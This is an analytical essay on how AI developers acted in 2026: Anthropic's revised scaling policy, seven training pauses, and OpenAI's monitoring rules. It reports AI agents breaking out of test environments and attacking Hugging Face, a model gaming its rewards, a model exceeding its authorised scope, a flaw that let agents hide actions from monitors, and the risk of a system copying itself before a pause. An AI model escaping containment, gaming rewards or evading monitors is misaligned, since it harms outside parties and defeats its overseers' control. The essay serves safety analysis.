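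AI researchers' forecasts have been unstable. Their median date for machines that can do every task better than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey, with most of the change coming between 2022 and 2023. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment doubled from one survey to the next. Opinions that change this much may change again before anyone has to decide on a launch. This is a reason to treat a median risk estimate of 10% as a rough sign of concern rather than a measurement.

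We could not infer how difficult alignment is from even a perfectly accurate risk estimate, because the risk also depends on what developers do. The illustrative table of routes shows this if we treat its figures as chances of avoiding catastrophe. Someone who expects developers to take the partly safe route, and gives the three worlds probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%, would put the risk at about 18%, close to the mean in AI Impacts' survey. Someone who expects a capability-first race, and gives the worlds probabilities of 78%, 20% and 2%, would arrive at the same estimate. The partly safe route is best for both, but its lead over alignment-first is only 0.010 for the first person and 0.044 for the second. To help with choosing a route, a survey would have to ask separately how hard respondents think alignment is and how carefully they expect developers to act.

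## What developers did when tests and incidents went badly

Developers' conduct in 2026 gives some evidence of how carefully they will act. Both the capability-first and partly safe routes require developers to stop when a test or an accident shows that a system is more dangerous than they thought. In the illustrative table of routes, with the earlier probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%, the partly safe route leads alignment-first by 0.0105 and capability-first by 0.112. If developers on the partly safe route do only as well as capability-first developers whenever they carry on after a clear warning, the route loses its lead over alignment-first when they carry on more than about 9% of the time (0.0105 ÷ 0.112).

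### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as its models reached set levels of ability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

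Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because it was hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards when in doubt, but because it was uncertain, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that no company could meet some of the later requirements alone. Any rule that requires a company to stop at a threshold depends on telling when a model has crossed it, and the evidence is likely to be ambiguous just when the rule should apply.

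Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still promises to delay the company's most capable models in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence of a significant lead, it will delay only while it believes the lead lasts. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can show that catastrophic risk is under control, it will delay until it has matched their precautions. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is level with Anthropic, which is when the race model predicts the most danger. Anthropic argues that if it paused then, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

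Critics saw Anthropic's change to its policy as a broken promise. One wrote, in the discussion of the LessWrong essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider labs' safety commitments worthless. GovAI points out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use. But outsiders have little reason to rely on a policy that a company can rewrite before a burdensome condition applies. The company's actions after a warning are better evidence of how it will behave.

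### Seven pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed some of their work at least seven times between April and November 2026. Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards.

| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Flawed practice tasks arriving faster than staff could check them | Changes to the tasks used in training | About a month | A rebuilt system and a new check of every repaired task |
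| OpenAI, after the July attack | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | Better isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | The same attack, and signs that Astra had dangerous hacking ability | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | New security rules, and more evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
| Anthropic, August | Its models' unauthorised access to real computer systems | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and the riskiest practice tasks | Several weeks, longer for some tasks | Automatic monitoring, manual review and stricter rules for testers |
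| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model's access to the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Repairs, tests of containment and no live internet |
| OpenAI, autumn | GPT-6.1 Astra's results in internal tests | The model's public release | No fixed end | Meeting the company's safety standards |
| Anthropic, November | A decision to raise its standards, with no incident | Pre-training of its next main model | At least six weeks | Enough progress on security by January |

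### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI missed an early chance to stop. By 4 July, agents taking a cybersecurity test had found ways to reach the internet, shared them on an improvised message board and caused an outage on an internal server. OpenAI says its security staff opened an investigation the next day. They blocked one route to the internet and later rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the message board, and the tests resumed. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

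The capability-first strategy requires developers to fix faults as they appear, but a developer can do this in good faith and still fix the wrong thing. The security staff repaired the server, and the agents went on behaving as before.

Once OpenAI knew about the attack, it quickly stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 7 August it decided that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help, a level of ability it calls "Critical". According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's own safety framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the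 right safeguards. Axios said this might be the first time a leading laboratory had slowed one of its own models because of its hacking ability.

OpenAI also adopted a standing rule that may matter more than the pause. If an automatic monitor finds that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue, which avoids some of the ambiguity that Anthropic found in its thresholds. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers.

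Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The delay to research probably cost more, but OpenAI did not publish a figure for it or say how much evidence of alignment it needed before restarting its largest run.

### Anthropic's partial halt

Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had entered real computer systems in three incidents, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the halt in training that followed. Most of the affected training had resumed by 31 August, but some practice tasks were still awaiting review.

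Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, in the middle of the same month, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The two statements are compatible, because a company can stop part of a model's training while the rest continues. But an agreement between companies would need a much more exact definition of a pause.

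Companies sometimes stop work before they face public embarrassment, as Anthropic did months before these incidents became public. In February it discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview, which had started to game its rewards. During the April freeze it found faults in more than 10% of its practice tasks and returned those tasks to use only after repairing them.

An experiment suggests that the few weeks spent checking practice tasks for ways to cheat were worthwhile, because such checks may prevent serious misbehaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 practice tasks that models could cheat on. In simulations, that model broke out of its test system and attacked other systems. None of the released models that Anthropic tested misbehaved to the same degree.

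Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. Anthropic also says in its later assessment of the incidents that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and a company that has promised to stop after a bad test result will not stop if the test misses the problem.

### The release of Astra and the delay of its successor

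OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later, less than four weeks after slowing its development. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 chips. OpenAI at first restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

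OpenAI defended the release in *Path to Astra* (2026) with tests based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. These are large improvements, but OpenAI had concentrated on teaching Astra to respect security limits. It also designed the first test around a known failure, so Astra's perfect score there is weak evidence about faults that nobody has noticed.

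In the next incident, 17 days after the release, a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI paused training and, during the pause, had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that they succeeded, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI made repairs and restarted training on 1 October.

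OpenAI now trains its most capable models on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had said that cutting data centres off from the internet would practically require moving research teams into them. He doubted that the gain in safety was worth the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI made the change after enough incidents, which suggests that companies can overestimate the difficulty of a precaution before they have a strong reason to try it.

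In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, lists the model as an example of one held back to meet the company's safety standards. Of the seven pauses, this is the clearest case of a developer withholding a model because an alignment test went badly. It is also a reason not to rely on past success, since OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date only weeks earlier.

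### Calls for a slower pace

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They argued that the world might need the option, and that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

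In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei went further and proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day.

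Developers still had reasons to race after agreeing in principle. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump. OpenAI said it would not sell shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work. Anthropic sold shares in November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest such sale in history. It announced the delay to its next model 11 days later, too late to endanger the sale, though the delay was still a risk for its new shareholders.

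Amodei's second essay, which accompanied that announcement, proposed five principles for a federal law. According to UA.News, they would require companies to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous.

The US government has so far relied on a voluntary accord, which six companies signed at the White House on 29 September. Officials met the companies again on 3 December to set deadlines, which are listed in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and will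 "aim" to have a board committee review its compliance. The auditors could help outsiders learn when something has gone wrong, but none of these milestones commits a company to stop.

### How reliable the companies were

The pauses are evidence that competition does not make stopping impossible. In February, industry leaders were suggesting that no company could slow down alone, but by the end of the year OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed down without first securing a promise from the other. They also moved people away from more profitable work. In the spring, Anthropic shifted about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety.

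But the pauses were short. OpenAI's two general stops in training lasted 25 days in total. Even the least generous version of Greenblatt's Plan C gives a company two months for safety work, and the earlier example of automated research with human checking needed 1.8 years. A company can usually stop for a few weeks without losing its position, so these cases provide little evidence about whether it would accept a delay long enough for a rival to overtake it.

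OpenAI also ended its pauses mainly because it had improved containment. The company says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it depends heavily on isolating its models. This policy is reasonable on a partly safe route, but it lets training resume before anyone understands why a model misbehaved.

The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, told Huamani and Chan that people could judge success in AI as they do for airlines, which have to be on time and not crash. But when a regulator grounds a type of aircraft, airlines cannot decide for themselves that it is safe to fly again.

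Outside checks on OpenAI were much weaker. In a pilot review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in its internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI also restarted training three weeks before announcing it on 23 October. A rival that had promised to pause as long as OpenAI did could have waited three weeks too long, and would have been slower to trust such an arrangement again.

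OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document their safety case in a structured way before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this when it resumed training three days later.

Seven pauses are too few to establish the 91% reliability that the partly safe route needed in the opening example. Even if developers had stopped after all seven of seven independent warnings, a developer who stops only 65% of the time would have about a 5% chance of the same record (0.65⁷). Showing with the same confidence that developers stop at least 91% of the time would take about 32 warnings in a row, each followed by a proper stop. A list of pauses also leaves out warnings that people ignored or misunderstood, such as the outage on 4 July.

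### Systems that could prevent their own correction

In every case, people noticed the problem while they could still stop the system and repair the damage. MIRI's argument is about a system whose problems people would notice too late to do either. The events of 2026 would probably have looked much the same whether or not developers could stop a far more capable model.

Some of the details are worrying, though. OpenAI says that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction in their test environment. A newer model, built to work for long periods, often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. One weakness that METR and Redwood found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. After its own exercise in September, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially" exploit while hiding from its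 monitors. Harder routes may still exist, and a more capable system could exploit them.

People may also become less able to judge an alarm for themselves. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. Its staff would then rely on one system's warnings to decide when to stop another, and Yudkowsky's example of two systems making a deal would become a practical concern.

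OpenAI's August rules allow about an hour between the first sign of trouble and a pause, because the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes and staff then have another 30 to investigate. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so staff could still have stopped most of it after an hour's delay. But if a system could copy itself to outside computers within that hour, the copy would still be running after staff paused the original.
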